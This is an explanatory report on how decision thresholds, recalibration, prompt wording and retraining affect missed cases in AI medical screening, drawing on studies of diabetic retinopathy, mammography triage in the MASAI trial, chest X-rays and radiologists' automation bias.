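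A doctor can adjust to each patient in a consultation, but a screening programme can't easily do this because it applies one threshold to millions of people without consulting each of them. The body that runs the programme is best placed to decide how many extra false alarms are acceptable for each additional cancer found, since it pays for the recalls and answers for the missed cancers, while a vendor does neither. It should ask people who have had false alarms and people whose cancers were missed, then publish the result in a form that anyone can dispute, such as "up to 40 extra false alarms for one more cancer". The vendor would then find the threshold that fits this limit.

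A country can set one national rate and still use different thresholds in different places. In the Chinese study, the best-value setting had a sensitivity of 96.9% in cities, where 8.1% of patients needed referral, and 94.7% in rural areas, where 5.4% did. Adjusting how often people are screened to their risk can also reduce false alarms without preventing fewer deaths. In one of Alagoz and colleagues' simulations, women at low risk got no further screening while their risk stayed low, and those at higher than average risk were screened every year. This prevented slightly more deaths than screening everyone every two years (7.2 per 1,000 women instead of 6.8) and caused 8% fewer false alarms. Women who were no longer invited would bear the risk of any cancer that developed anyway, so they should also have a say in the rate.

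## Moving the threshold and retraining the model

Once a programme has decided how many false alarms it will accept for one more detected case, the easiest way to correct a model that defaults to normal is to lower its decision threshold. This leaves the network unchanged, and the hospital needs only the model's scores for local patients with known diagnoses. Retraining takes far more work and often achieves little more than a new threshold would.

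### Moving the threshold on local cases

Poschkamp, Kantz and colleagues (2025), in *Customizing AI‐based screening with real‐world data*, did this at a German diabetes centre with RetCAD, a commercial program that scores diabetic retinopathy from 0 to 5. On the manufacturer's scale, a score above 2 means moderate disease or worse, the usual point for referral. An ophthalmologist also examined every patient. Of the 1,618 patients with photographs, 267 had moderate or severe disease. The counts, d-prime and c below follow from the published rates:

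| Refer if the score is above | Cases found | False alarms | Sensitivity | Specificity | d-prime | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (manufacturer) | 188 | 83 | 70.4% | 93.9% | 2.1 | 0.50 |
| 1.02 (best Youden index) | 232 | 234 | 86.9% | 82.7% | 2.1 | −0.09 |
| 0.1 (the team's choice) | 250 | 418 | 93.6% | 69.1% | 2.0 | −0.51 |

Lowering the threshold changed the program's clear bias toward normal into an equally clear bias toward disease, but its ability to tell the two groups apart stayed the same. All three rows are points on one ROC curve, with an AUC of 0.915. Lowering the threshold from 2 to 1.02 added 3.4 false alarms for each extra case found, and lowering it from 1.02 to 0.1 added about 10. The last 17 patients with disease scored no higher than 933 patients without it, so a still lower threshold would have added many more false alarms for each extra case.

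Poschkamp and colleagues chose the thresholds and measured the results on the same patients, which makes the results look slightly better than they would on new patients. A threshold of 0.1 is also sensitive to small changes in scores, because two thirds of all eyes scored between 0 and 0.1. If a new camera raised scores by a few hundredths, many more healthy people could be referred to the eye clinic.

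A hospital should therefore choose the threshold on one set of patients and check it on another, and the first set needs enough ill people. In *TRUST*, Shafie, Hamilton and colleagues (2026) tested classifiers that clear mammograms without a radiologist. Their Canadian collection had 30 cancers for choosing the threshold and 119 for checking it. To catch at least 98% of 30 cancers, a threshold has to catch all 30. The standard classifier's threshold did that, but it missed at least 3 of the other 119 and so fell short of 98%.

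Chance alone can easily produce such a shortfall. If the threshold is set just below the lowest-scoring of 30 cancers, there is a 1 in 20 chance that more than 9.5% of future cancers will score below it. With 300 cancers, the 9.5% falls to 1%, but at 6 cancers per 1,000 women, finding 300 takes 50,000 examinations.

In *When Single-Dataset Conclusions Fail*, Musayev (2026) saw a similar pattern in 45 classification tasks. Choosing a threshold on separate data raised F1 by 0.059 on average. The gain was largest, at 0.120, when there were 15 to 40 negative cases for each positive one, and fell to 0.045 when there were more than 100. Musayev suspects that the rarest classes had too few positive cases to set the threshold reliably. The tasks used handwritten digits, small tables of measurements and artificial data, so the gains may not be the same size for X-rays.

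Some products don't allow any of this. IDx-DR, the other program in the German study, returns only a grade, and its users have to accept the manufacturer's threshold.

### Recalibrating the scores

A threshold based on the harms of the two errors, such as the 4.8% in the breast-screening example, works only if the scores are calibrated. Recalibration adjusts scores that are not. Both common methods work on the logit, the logarithm of the odds:

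temperature scaling: new logit = logit / *T*

Platt scaling: new logit = *a* × logit + *b*

The hospital fits *T*, or *a* and *b*, using cases that the network did not train on. Suppose that 10% of the patients with a score of 2% are ill. The logits of 2% and 10% are −3.9 and −2.2, so setting *a* to 1 and *b* to 1.7 raises the score to 10%. With a threshold of 4.8%, the system now flags these patients, whereas before the correction it cleared them.

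Temperature scaling cannot change any yes/no answer at a threshold of 50%. It divides each logit by a positive number, which cannot move the logit across zero, the value that corresponds to 50%. In *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (Albzour and Lam, 2026), temperature scaling reduced a classifier's calibration error from 0.053 to 0.025, while accuracy stayed at 96.6%. A model that defaults to normal will therefore still miss the same patients at the 50% threshold, even though its probabilities are better calibrated.

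Platt scaling can change answers, but with a positive *a* it preserves the order of the scores, so it does not improve discrimination either.

A well-calibrated model can also need a new threshold, as the faint density in the screening example showed. Musayev found practically no correlation (−0.09) between how badly calibrated a model was and how much it gained from a new threshold.

### Getting a score from a language model

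A vision-language model that returns only words has no visible threshold to move. If the software reveals the probabilities of the first word, a score is easy to calculate:

score = P(Yes) / [P(Yes) + P(No)]

Lotfinia and colleagues add up the probabilities of spelling variants such as "Yes", "yes" and "YES" before dividing. The user can then set a threshold on the resulting score, as with a classifier. Farina and colleagues corrected MedGemma's answers on pneumonia this way.

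The score is less meaningful when the model was unlikely to write either "Yes" or "No". If "Yes" has a probability of 0.2% and "No" has 0.1%, the score is 67%, although the model would almost certainly have written something else. Farina and colleagues found very low probabilities for both words in NV-Reason-CXR-3B, while in CheXOne-3B the two words had nearly all the probability. Such a score may still rank patients, but it can't be read as a probability of disease. The method also fails for a model that writes out its reasoning first, because its first word is part of the reasoning, not the answer. Lotfinia and colleagues excluded DeepSeek-R1-7B from their calibration analysis for this reason.

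When the software hides the probabilities, prompting the model for a confidence score can work instead. GPT-5.4 missed nearly all the pulmonary oedema in the test by Haupt and colleagues, but its confidence scores ranked the X-rays well. If the scores for X-rays with and without oedema followed bell curves of equal width, a threshold on them could bring both sensitivity and specificity to about 76%.

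Another option is to ask the model the same question many times with random sampling and use the share of "yes" answers as the score. This works only if the model's answers vary. Qwen2.5-VL gave "Yes" an average probability of 2.6% on X-rays with a pneumothorax, and at that probability ten attempts would produce no "yes" 77% of the time.

Güzel, Özenbaş and Saravi (2026), in *Performance of Multimodal Large Language Models in Detection and Position Assessment*, asked three models about tubes and catheters on 50 chest X-rays, three times each. They measured how consistent the answers were using kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement by chance. For feeding tubes, kappa was 0.79 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.20 with GPT-4o. Repeated sampling would therefore give GPT-4o a wide range of scores, but a hospital has to test whether the higher ones go to the right patients.

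### Wording as a hidden threshold

Rewording a prompt can change a model's answers as much as moving the threshold does. Güzel and colleagues tested the models on 103 X-rays with three prompts: a detailed one, one that also asked for step-by-step reasoning, and a short one. GPT-4o detected 32% of breathing tubes with the short prompt and 80% with the step-by-step one. Across the three prompts, sensitivity for feeding tubes ranged from 24% to 85% for GPT-4o, but only from 54% to 73% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and from 47% to 59% for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite.

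No wording was best for everything. The short prompt raised Gemini's sensitivity for Swan–Ganz catheters, thin lines that run through the heart, from 20% to 70%. Sensitivity alone does not show whether a prompt helped a model detect more or only made it answer "present" more often. The one-word prompt that Kale and Bajwa tried on HuatuoGPT-Vision only made the model answer "present" more often, which raised both hits and false alarms.

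A prompt can include an explicit rule for doubtful cases. The yes/no prompt for chest X-rays in *Single-Pass Decision Scores Enable Rapid Classification with Adjustable Thresholds* (2026) tells the model to answer "no" if the evidence is indeterminate, which makes "normal" the default. Güzel and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 the opposite rule, telling it to call a tube's position abnormal if it was uncertain. It still missed all 48 misplaced breathing and feeding tubes in the main test of 4,813 X-rays. Presumably the rule has no effect when the model does not treat a case as uncertain.

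McLaughlin, Shubin and colleagues (2026), in *Is There Knowledge Left to Extract?*, give enough detail to see both kinds of error. They asked four small open models about 50 X-rays with pneumonia and 50 without findings, in six wordings. MedGemma's sensitivity and specificity follow from its published F1 scores and numbers of correct answers:

| Wording | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
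| A) Pneumonia, B) No pneumonia | 12% | 100% |
| Does this image contain pneumonia? | 44% | 100% |
| A) No pneumonia, B) Pneumonia | 50% | 100% |
| Does it contain pneumonia? (with a list of signs) | 54% | 98% |
| Is this image abnormal? | 62% | 74% |
| Is this image normal? | about 67% | about 73% |

Swapping the two answer options quadrupled sensitivity without adding any false alarms. MedGemma could evidently recognize many of these cases, but the first wording set the threshold for reporting them far too high. The test included only 50 healthy patients, however, so a specificity of 100% is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 7%.

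Better prompt wording cannot help a model whose answers don't depend on the image. LLaVA-Med classified all 100 patients as ill with four of the wordings and all 100 as healthy with the other two.

The team also asked each model to describe the image in detail, then had GPT-5.1 make the diagnosis from the description alone. A free description might reveal information that a yes/no question suppresses. The results were modest. MedGemma's F1 for pneumonia rose from 59% to 64%, but its share of correct answers stayed at about 70%. It gained one point on brain tumours, where it already did well, and the models stayed near chance on breast tissue under the microscope. The largest gain was on skin cancer, where Gemma's F1 rose 23 points to 65%. But half of the skin images showed cancer, so a program that reported cancer in every image would have scored 67%.

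Adding labelled example images to the prompt has an equally unpredictable effect: it made GPT-5.2 more sensitive on retinal photographs and MedGemma-1.5 less sensitive. A hospital should treat any change to a prompt as a new threshold and measure both error rates again. It should also count refusals. In McLaughlin and colleagues' study, MedGemma refused or gave no clear answer 38% of the time across the four tasks when the prompt didn't tell it to answer in one word, compared with 1% when it did.

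### Retraining with a different penalty

Class weights make errors on the rare class count for more during training. *ReclAIm* (2025), a system for maintaining medical image classifiers, uses a common formula:

weight of a class = number of images / (number of classes × number of images in that class)

For 1,000 mammograms with 6 cancers, the weights are 83 for cancer and 0.50 for healthy, a ratio of 166. The trained network then outputs odds 166 times the true odds. For the faint density, odds of 0.06 become 10, so the score rises from 5.7% to 91% and a threshold of 50% flags it. But lowering the threshold to 0.6%, the prevalence, without retraining would flag exactly the same images.

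Logit adjustment makes the equivalence explicit. With *p* as the network's output and π as the prevalence in training,

adjusted logit = log[*p*/(1 − *p*)] − log[π/(1 − π)]

For the faint density this is −2.8 + 5.1 = 2.3, which is again 91%. Logit adjustment applied after training is the same as moving the threshold. Developers can also build the correction into the training penalty. According to *Improved Balanced Classification with Theoretically Grounded Loss Functions* (2025), that version leads to the best possible balanced accuracy if there is enough data. *Correcting Class Imbalance in Prior-Data Fitted Networks for Tabular Classification* (2026) found the same optimum on tables of data by moving the threshold alone, with balanced accuracy peaking when the threshold was close to the prevalence. But balanced accuracy is a questionable target for breast screening because of the exchange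 rate it implies between missed cancers and false alarms.

Focal loss reduces the influence of easy images, whichever class they belong to. If *p*ₜ is the probability that the network gave to the correct label, the penalty is

−α(1 − *p*ₜ)^γ log *p*ₜ

where α is an optional class weight and γ is often 2. A healthy mammogram that the network already calls 99% normal has its penalty multiplied by 0.01², or 0.0001, while a cancer that it gives only 10% keeps 81% of its penalty. Thousands of obvious healthy cases therefore no longer dominate training.

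Without α, though, focal loss does not stop a model from defaulting to "normal". For images of which 5.7% show cancer, the penalty is lowest when the model outputs about 26%. This overstates the probability of cancer but is still below 50%. Penalties that treat the two classes differently also distort the probabilities, but Platt scaling corrects this with little effort, according to *Eye-Specific Supervision and Fellow-Eye Leakage Audit for Multi-Disease Binocular Fundus Recognition* (2026).

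If a network had unlimited data, moving its threshold would provide every benefit of class weights or logit adjustment. Real networks have limited data, so a heavier penalty might make one learn a rare sign that it otherwise would not. The evidence that this happens is mixed. *DAL* (2026), which proposes a new penalty of this kind, cites a systematic study in which such penalties consistently beat plain cross-entropy on medical images. If that study left cross-entropy at its default threshold, some of the advantage would come from the threshold rather than the penalty.

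Retraining looks less useful in comparisons that also let the threshold move. In Musayev's tasks, class weights plus a new threshold raised F1 by 0.055, compared with 0.059 for a new threshold alone. Adding synthetic positive cases with SMOTE raised the average gain to 0.076, mostly because it helped small neural networks. In *Fault detection and diagnosis for the engine electrical system* (2025), a study of rocket engines, moving the threshold gave the best classification and did not affect calibration, while the other corrections classified about as well but made calibration worse. Neither study used medical scans, but Chen and colleagues' results on bone X-rays are consistent with this, since repeating abnormal images barely raised F1.

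Shafie and colleagues ran the most relevant test, using mammograms. Adding focal loss to cross-entropy changed the AUC from 0.716 to 0.715 in one collection and from 0.722 to 0.727 in the other. They had more success with a penalty based on the threshold. At the start of each pass through the data, their program calculates the score below which it could clear mammograms safely. It then penalizes every cancer image that scores below that threshold or less than 0.10 above it.

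In the larger collection, the standard classifier could clear 7.0% of examinations while catching at least 98% of cancers, and the new one could clear 14.3%. The new classifier's AUC was slightly lower, at 0.714, so it improved only at the low end of the scores, where a screening programme needs the improvement. These figures depend on a handful of cancers. I calculate from the published error bounds that the standard classifier missed 7 and the new one missed 6. The new method also did better in the Canadian collection, including when it had trained only on the larger one, so the improvement is probably real, but its size is uncertain. All versions trained on batches in which a quarter of the images showed cancer, so the study does not compare the new penalty with training at the natural prevalence.

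Retraining is most worthwhile when it gives the network information it lacked, such as better labels, sharper images or more examples of the missed disease. MedScope-4B, for example, began to detect pneumothorax in new patients only after its developers added more X-rays that showed it. Training a report-writing model only on positive findings can also make it default to "normal" less often, but it may then report disease that isn't there.

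### A third answer for uncertain cases

A model can also return "uncertain" for some cases and send those images to a human reader. Coverage is the share of cases that the model decides itself. As coverage falls, the error rate among those cases should fall too, and it should fall faster if the model's mistakes are concentrated among its least confident answers.

Albzour and Lam compared a single network with the average of two networks on 917 images of cervical cells. On all the images, the error rates were similar, at 3.4% for the single network and 2.7% for the pair. When they kept only the most confident answers, the single network made its first error at 18.3% coverage (the share of images kept), and the pair made none up to 72.8%. A laboratory could then have read the other 249 images by hand and caught all 25 of the pair's errors. The two coverage figures are fragile, because one confident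 mistake ends an error-free run. But the pair also had the lower average error across all levels of coverage in each of five separate test sets.

However, the pair missed 14 abnormal cells, compared with 10 for the single network. Error rates of this kind count a miss and a false alarm equally. Confidence is also a poor guide for a model such as Qwen2.5-VL, which missed pneumothorax with high confidence.

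Setting two thresholds on the disease score is safer than setting one. With RetCAD, a clinic could refer everyone above 2, clear everyone at or below 0.1 and have an ophthalmologist read the photographs in between. In the German study, this would have meant 271 referrals, 950 cleared patients and 397 photographs to read, 62 of them from patients with moderate or severe disease. Ophthalmologists who judged photographs in that study had a sensitivity of 78.2% and a specificity of 99.4%. At those rates, the combined system would find about 236 of the 267 cases with 85 false alarms, compared with 232 cases and 234 false alarms at the single threshold of 1.02. The real gain would be smaller, because photographs in the middle range are probably harder to read than average. The system would also still miss the 17 cases that scored 0.1 or below.

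A mammography system presented in Chicago in December 2026 uses three zones in a similar way. Hall (2026) reports in *Can an Emerging AI Framework Reduce Potential Automation Bias* that the system indicates when the radiologist should trust a positive AI result, trust a negative one or rely on their own judgement. Average sensitivity was 95% with this system, compared with 73.3% for standard AI and 61.7% for unassisted reading. Specificity and AUC did not differ significantly.

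That is a large improvement, but probably not one to expect in routine screening. Unassisted readers had a negative predictive value of 66.4%, which implies that roughly half of the cases were cancers. If the study left cases in the uncertain zone out of its count, sensitivity could also rise without anyone finding another cancer. Manisha Bahl, a radiologist on the team, said that the system still needs to be tested in larger reader studies and in varied screening populations.

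### Fixing the threshold before the trial

Developers can make almost any threshold look good if they choose it after seeing the results. The trial of IDx-DR, the first autonomous diagnostic AI authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), ruled this out. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) describes how an outside firm locked the program with its threshold already set and kept the manufacturer away from it until the data were final. The targets, which the team had discussed with the FDA, were 85.0% for sensitivity and 82.5% for specificity.

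Of the 819 patients in the analysis, 198 had more than mild retinopathy, and the program caught 173 of them. Its official sensitivity was 87.2%, and its specificity was 90.7% after correcting for the extra high-risk patients the team had recruited. The 95% interval for sensitivity was 81.8% to 91.2%, so the true figure could be below the 85% target. Formally, the trial only had to rule out a sensitivity of 75%. An almost identical version had reached 97% sensitivity on a laboratory dataset. Abràmoff and colleagues attribute the drop to a stricter reference standard, photographs by newly trained clinic staff and a less selected group of patients.

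In Poschkamp and colleagues' German clinic, IDx-DR did about as well as in the trial on the photographs it accepted, with a sensitivity of 90.2% and a specificity of 83.0%. But it rejected the photographs of 25.5% of patients, and another 7.8% lacked the images it needed. Staff had not used drops to widen the pupils, whereas about a quarter of the trial patients needed them. The study also reports a sensitivity of 52.7%, which counts every ill patient without a result as missed. If the clinic instead referred every patient without a result, it would miss only 18 of 313 ill patients, a sensitivity of 94%, but it would refer 900 of its 1,716 patients, most of them unnecessarily.

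A model's measured sensitivity can depend as much on the reference standard as on the clinic where it is tested. *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management* describes a test of IDx-DR on patients in a Dutch diabetes programme. The system's sensitivity for referable disease was 91% under one grading system and 68% under another, with specificity almost unchanged.

EyeArt, a competing program cleared by the FDA in 2020, tends to err toward reporting disease. *The Value of Automated Diabetic Retinopathy Screening with the EyeArt System* reports a sensitivity of 91.3% and a specificity of 91.1% over more than 100,000 visits. In Oslo, its sensitivity for referable disease was 89.7% and its specificity was 83.0%, according to *Comparison of Validity and Reliability of Manual Consensus Grading*.

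Ophthalmologists also examined some of the patients in EyeArt's clinical trial. According to the review *Artificial intelligence-driven transformations in diabetes care*, the doctors caught 27% of cases of more than mild retinopathy with a specificity of 99%, while EyeArt caught 96% with a specificity of 88%. This gives a c of 1.5 for the doctors and −0.3 for the program, so here the doctors defaulted to normal rather than the program.

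Results elsewhere are mostly good but uneven. *Diagnostic test accuracy of artificial intelligence in screening for referable diabetic retinopathy* pooled prospective studies up to early 2023 and found a sensitivity of 95.3% and a specificity of 92.0% per patient. At an Indian public health centre, the program in *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings* had a sensitivity of 78.9% and a specificity of 98.1% for referable retinopathy. For macular oedema, which can also threaten sight, it detected only 26.5% of cases, with a specificity of 99.7%.

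## Using the model in a screening programme and watching for misses

The harm from a wrong "normal" depends on who else reads the image. A model used as a second check runs after a radiologist has reached a decision. If it fails to flag a tumour, the patient is no worse off than without the model, as long as the radiologist did not read less carefully because a check was coming. In triage, the model's score determines how many people read each image, so a tumour with a low score is read by one person instead of two. When the model clears patients alone, nobody reads the image, and a missed tumour goes undetected until the patient develops symptoms or attends the next screen.

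Triage should miss few extra cancers. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023) cites a meta-analysis in which a second reader found 0.44 extra cancers per 1,000 women. A programme that dropped the second reader for randomly chosen women would therefore miss about 4 cancers per 10,000 of them, and one that chose the women using a model that can tell high risk from low should miss far fewer.

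### Triage in the MASAI trial

The Swedish trial MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) tested triage on 105,934 women at four sites between April 2021 and December 2022. A computer randomly assigned each mammogram to standard double reading or to Transpara, a commercial program that gives every examination a risk score from 1 to 10. Each score was meant to cover about a tenth of all examinations.

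One radiologist read each mammogram with a score from 1 to 9, and two read each one with a score of 10. The radiologists could see the score from the start. For scores of 8 to 10, the program also marked suspicious spots, and the radiologists turned on these marks after a first look at the images. The top 1% of mammograms had an extra flag, and the radiologists were told to recall the women concerned unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

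The cancer and workload figures come from *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025). The last three rows come from *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026). The counts of interval cancers are calculated from the rates published in the 2026 paper.

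| | AI-supported | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers within two years | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The radiologists did 44% fewer readings, almost entirely because more than nine in ten women had one reader instead of two. They still found 76 more cancers, with only seven more false alarms. Interval cancers, the trial's main outcome, were 12% less common, but the difference is not statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more. The trial was designed to rule out an increase of 20%, and it narrowly did.

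Most of the gain in sensitivity came from the extra cancers found at screening. If the number of interval cancers had stayed at 93, the 338 cancers found at screening would still have raised sensitivity to 78.4%. The AI group had 65 more cancers in total than the other group, although randomly assigned groups should have about the same number. Some of that difference may be chance. The rest must be cancers that would otherwise have been found later or never.

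The tumour details give mixed evidence on whether the extra cancers would have caused harm. Each group had only three low-grade in situ cancers, the kind most often suspected of being harmless, and the AI group had 12 more high-grade ones. But 33 of the 53 extra invasive cancers were grade I, which tends to grow slowly. If the AI program mainly brought diagnoses forward, the next screening round should find fewer cancers in the AI group.

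#### Why the program did not default to normal

The program flagged 3,800 women, or 7.2% of its group, by giving them a score of 10. Even if all 338 cancers had been among them, only 9% of these women would have had cancer. The scale ranks women against each other, so a mammogram could get a second reader even if the probability of cancer was below 50%. Such a low threshold makes sense when a flag leads only to a second reading.

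The radiologists then dismissed most of the flags. They recalled 2.1% of the women in the AI group, and only 39% of those with the extra flag. AI in screening therefore need not lean toward normal, because which way it leans depends on the threshold the programme sets and what happens after a flag. The AI and the radiologists together still leaned toward normal, as almost any programme that recalls 2% of women will, but less than radiologists without AI did. By the signal-detection formulas, c was 0.66 with AI and 0.77 without it, and d-prime was 3.0 with AI and 2.8 without it.

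MASAI did not measure how the program performs on its own. The program probably gives low scores to many faint cancers. Lång and colleagues cite studies of the same version in which 87–90% of cancers found at screening had a score of 10, but only 45% of interval cancers did. The AI group also had fewer invasive lobular cancers found at screening (31 versus 40). This difference may be due to chance, but it deserves attention because this type of cancer can be hard to see on a mammogram.

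Other programmes may not get the same result. All the mammograms came from one make of machine, the radiologists knew which group each woman was in, and Sweden recalls few women. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review of studies published up to 2025, notes that the evidence for increased detection comes from one randomised trial of one AI system in one country.

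### Clearing patients with no human reader

Nobody has run a trial like MASAI in which the program alone cleared women. The evidence comes from old mammograms whose outcome is known. *Artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway* gives the scores for 13,896 examinations, deliberately including 1,254 cancers. Adding up the scores from the bottom shows what a programme would lose by clearing women without a reader:

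| Scores cleared | Healthy women cleared | Screen-detected cancers lost | Interval cancers in the cleared group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24% | 3 of 949 (0.3%) | 23 of 305 (7.5%) |
| 1 to 3 | 41% | 6 of 949 (0.6%) | 47 of 305 (15.4%) |
| 1 to 5 | 58% | 15 of 949 (1.6%) | 74 of 305 (24.3%) |
| 1 to 7 | 73% | 26 of 949 (2.7%) | 109 of 305 (35.7%) |

Only the cases in the third column are new misses. Two radiologists had already missed the interval cancers, so clearing these women would have lost a chance to find those cancers but would not have made the programme worse.

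At the cancer rates of MASAI's control group, clearing scores 1 to 7 would save about 147,000 readings per 100,000 women and miss about 14 cancers that screening would otherwise detect, or roughly one cancer for every 11,000 readings saved. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how the radiologists use the time.

The missed cancers may be less dangerous than average. Diagnostic Imaging (2025) describes an American study in which AI rated 58.2% of ordinary mammograms and 68.1% of three-dimensional ones as low risk. The cancers it missed were often smaller and without microscopic spread to the lymph nodes. This is less worrying if the next screen catches them, but screening is meant to find small cancers that have not spread.

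The review of ten years of studies concludes that there is not yet enough evidence to let AI replace the radiologist. AI systems working alone had a pooled AUC of about 0.89, but the AUC in a new setting could plausibly be anywhere from 0.73 to 0.96. A screening programme would therefore have to test the AI's threshold on its own mammograms before using it to clear women automatically.

#### Chest X-rays

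AI that clears chest X-rays without a radiologist is getting closer to routine use. *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* (Nash, Vaz and colleagues, 2026) notes that a program made by Oxipit has a European CE mark for reporting normal X-rays on its own. Studies of such programs report sensitivities above 99% and specificities between 28% and 67% when the developers set the threshold for this purpose.

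The higher the program's specificity, the fewer normal X-rays radiologists have to read. Suppose 200 of 1,000 X-rays are abnormal. At a sensitivity of 99%, the program clears 2 abnormal X-rays and between 224 and 536 normal ones, depending on its specificity, so between 1 in 113 and 1 in 269 cleared patients has a missed abnormality. *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* gives the share of abnormal chest X-rays as 1% to 20%. At 1%, the same program would miss an abnormality in fewer than 1 in 2,700 of the patients it clears.

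These rates also depend on what counts as normal. Studies disagree on whether an old scar or a harmless variation belongs in the normal group, and a stricter definition leaves fewer X-rays to clear. Nash and colleagues add that a correct "normal" result can mislead if nobody considers the patient's history and symptoms. A lifelong smoker with a cough and weight loss may need a CT scan even if the X-ray shows nothing.

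### A second check after the radiologist

As a backstop, the model checks for disease that a human reader has overlooked. *Large-scale AI-guided liver malignancy diagnosis* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested LiON, a program that looks for liver cancer on CT scans with contrast dye, as an extra reader for 10,333 patients in routine care. Together, the program and doctors found 51 overlooked lesions, 15 of them malignant (about one per 690 patients), which led to 37 amended reports.

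The study had no comparison group, so it cannot show whether the patients lived longer as a result, or how many of the lesions a doctor would soon have noticed anyway. It also took place in ordinary hospital care, where liver disease is far more common than in screening. A randomised trial of AI-assisted liver CT, planned to include 40,000 patients, started in August 2026, according to its registry entry on Tundra Space, *A Multicenter Randomized Controlled Trial of AI-Assisted Reading Compared With Standard Radiology*. Radiologists in the trial see the AI result only after saving their own first assessment.

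Researchers have tested a similar arrangement in breast screening. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes ScreenTrustCAD, a study in which AI read mammograms alongside two radiologists who could not see its results. Any examination the AI scored above a set threshold went to a consensus meeting, even if neither radiologist had flagged it. Reading by two radiologists and the AI did better than conventional double reading.

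The main drawback of a backstop is the extra work its flags create. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* reports that the number of cases needing a joint decision rose by 38% when ScreenTrustCAD used AI in place of the second radiologist. A backstop that defaults to normal adds little work and does little harm, but it also catches few cancers, because the ones it misses are likely to be the faint ones that the radiologist overlooked.

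### When people and models miss the same cancer

If a radiologist and a model each missed 20% of cancers independently, together they would miss only 4%. In practice they miss more, partly because both are more likely to miss faint cancers. Their misses also overlap because the disease is rare and because the model's answer influences the radiologist.

#### Rare disease makes people miss more

People who rarely see a target become worse at finding it. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* describes a 2005 experiment in which Wolfe and colleagues asked volunteers to search images for a target. The volunteers missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

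Experienced radiologists show the same effect. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal work of an American hospital over nine months. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When six of them later read all 100 cases in one session, with cancer in half of the cases, they missed 12% of the same cancers. This resembles the effect of a low prior on a classifier, though people may also stop searching sooner.

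Triage makes cancer even rarer in the low-risk list. If scores were distributed as in Norway and cancer were as common as in MASAI's control group, a radiologist would find about one cancer in 2,500 mammograms with scores of 1 to 9, and about one in 22 with a score of 10. MASAI's designers hoped that showing radiologists the score would make them less quick to recall women with low scores and more alert when the score was 10, which they call a "beneficial bias". The bias is beneficial only for women whose scores are right. If a woman has cancer but her mammogram scores 3, only one radiologist reads it, and that radiologist has good reason to expect it to be normal.

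#### Readers tend to agree with a wrong "normal"

Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, asked ten readers from the British breast screening programme to read 60 cases without AI, and again with it six weeks later. The AI had missed a cancer in 14 of the cases. The readers' median sensitivity for these cancers fell from 71% without the AI to 39% with it. Eye tracking recorded slightly fewer and shorter pauses on the images with the AI, so the readers seem to have searched less thoroughly.

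If the AI misses 20% of all cancers, readers who catch 71% of those misses would leave about 6% of all cancers undetected, and readers who catch 39% would leave about 12%. The drop in detection may well be smaller in a clinic, because the team deliberately chose AI errors for almost half of the test cases.

The AI's false alarms did not mislead these readers in the same way. On 14 healthy women whom the AI had wrongly flagged, the readers' specificity rose from 21% without AI to 39% with it. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a normal mammogram on which the AI marked three spots, with suspicion scores of 35%, 35% and 10%. Six of the ten readers wrongly marked this woman for recall without AI, but only two did so with it, probably because the low scores reassured them. If so, a low threshold for showing marks may not stop readers from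 missing a faint cancer, because they also see its low score.

In *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023) gave radiologists invented AI results for chest X-rays, which the radiologists believed came from a real program. When the result was a wrong "normal", the radiologists missed 33.0% of the cancers, compared with 2.7% without AI. Wrong "abnormal" results raised the false-alarm rate from 51.4% to 86.0%.

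Drawing a box around the suspicious area in X-rays the AI called abnormal reduced the radiologists' misses to 20.7%, even though the cancers the AI missed had no box. Bernstein and colleagues think the boxes saved the radiologists effort, which left them more attention for the other X-rays. The analysis of misses covers only four cancers and five radiologists, so the percentages are very rough.

An experiment in Stockholm separates the effect of prevalence from that of AI. Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024), in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, took 758 old screening mammograms, half from women with cancer. New readers assessed them without AI and then with it. The d-prime and c values follow from the published counts:

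| Reading | Sensitivity | Specificity | d-prime | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original screening, cancer rare | 61% | 98% | 2.4 | 0.93 |
| Study, half with cancer, no AI | 81% | 67% | 1.3 | −0.22 |
| Study, half with cancer, with AI | 75% | 86% | 1.8 | 0.20 |

Reading a list with many cancers changed readers' strong lean toward normal into a slight lean toward disease. The study readers did not have the patients' medical histories, which may explain their lower d-prime. Using the AI then moved them back toward normal. Earlier researchers had set the AI's threshold to match the specificity of radiologists in ordinary screening, and at that threshold it had a sensitivity of 69% and a specificity of 96%. With the AI, the readers' results fell between those figures and their own earlier results.

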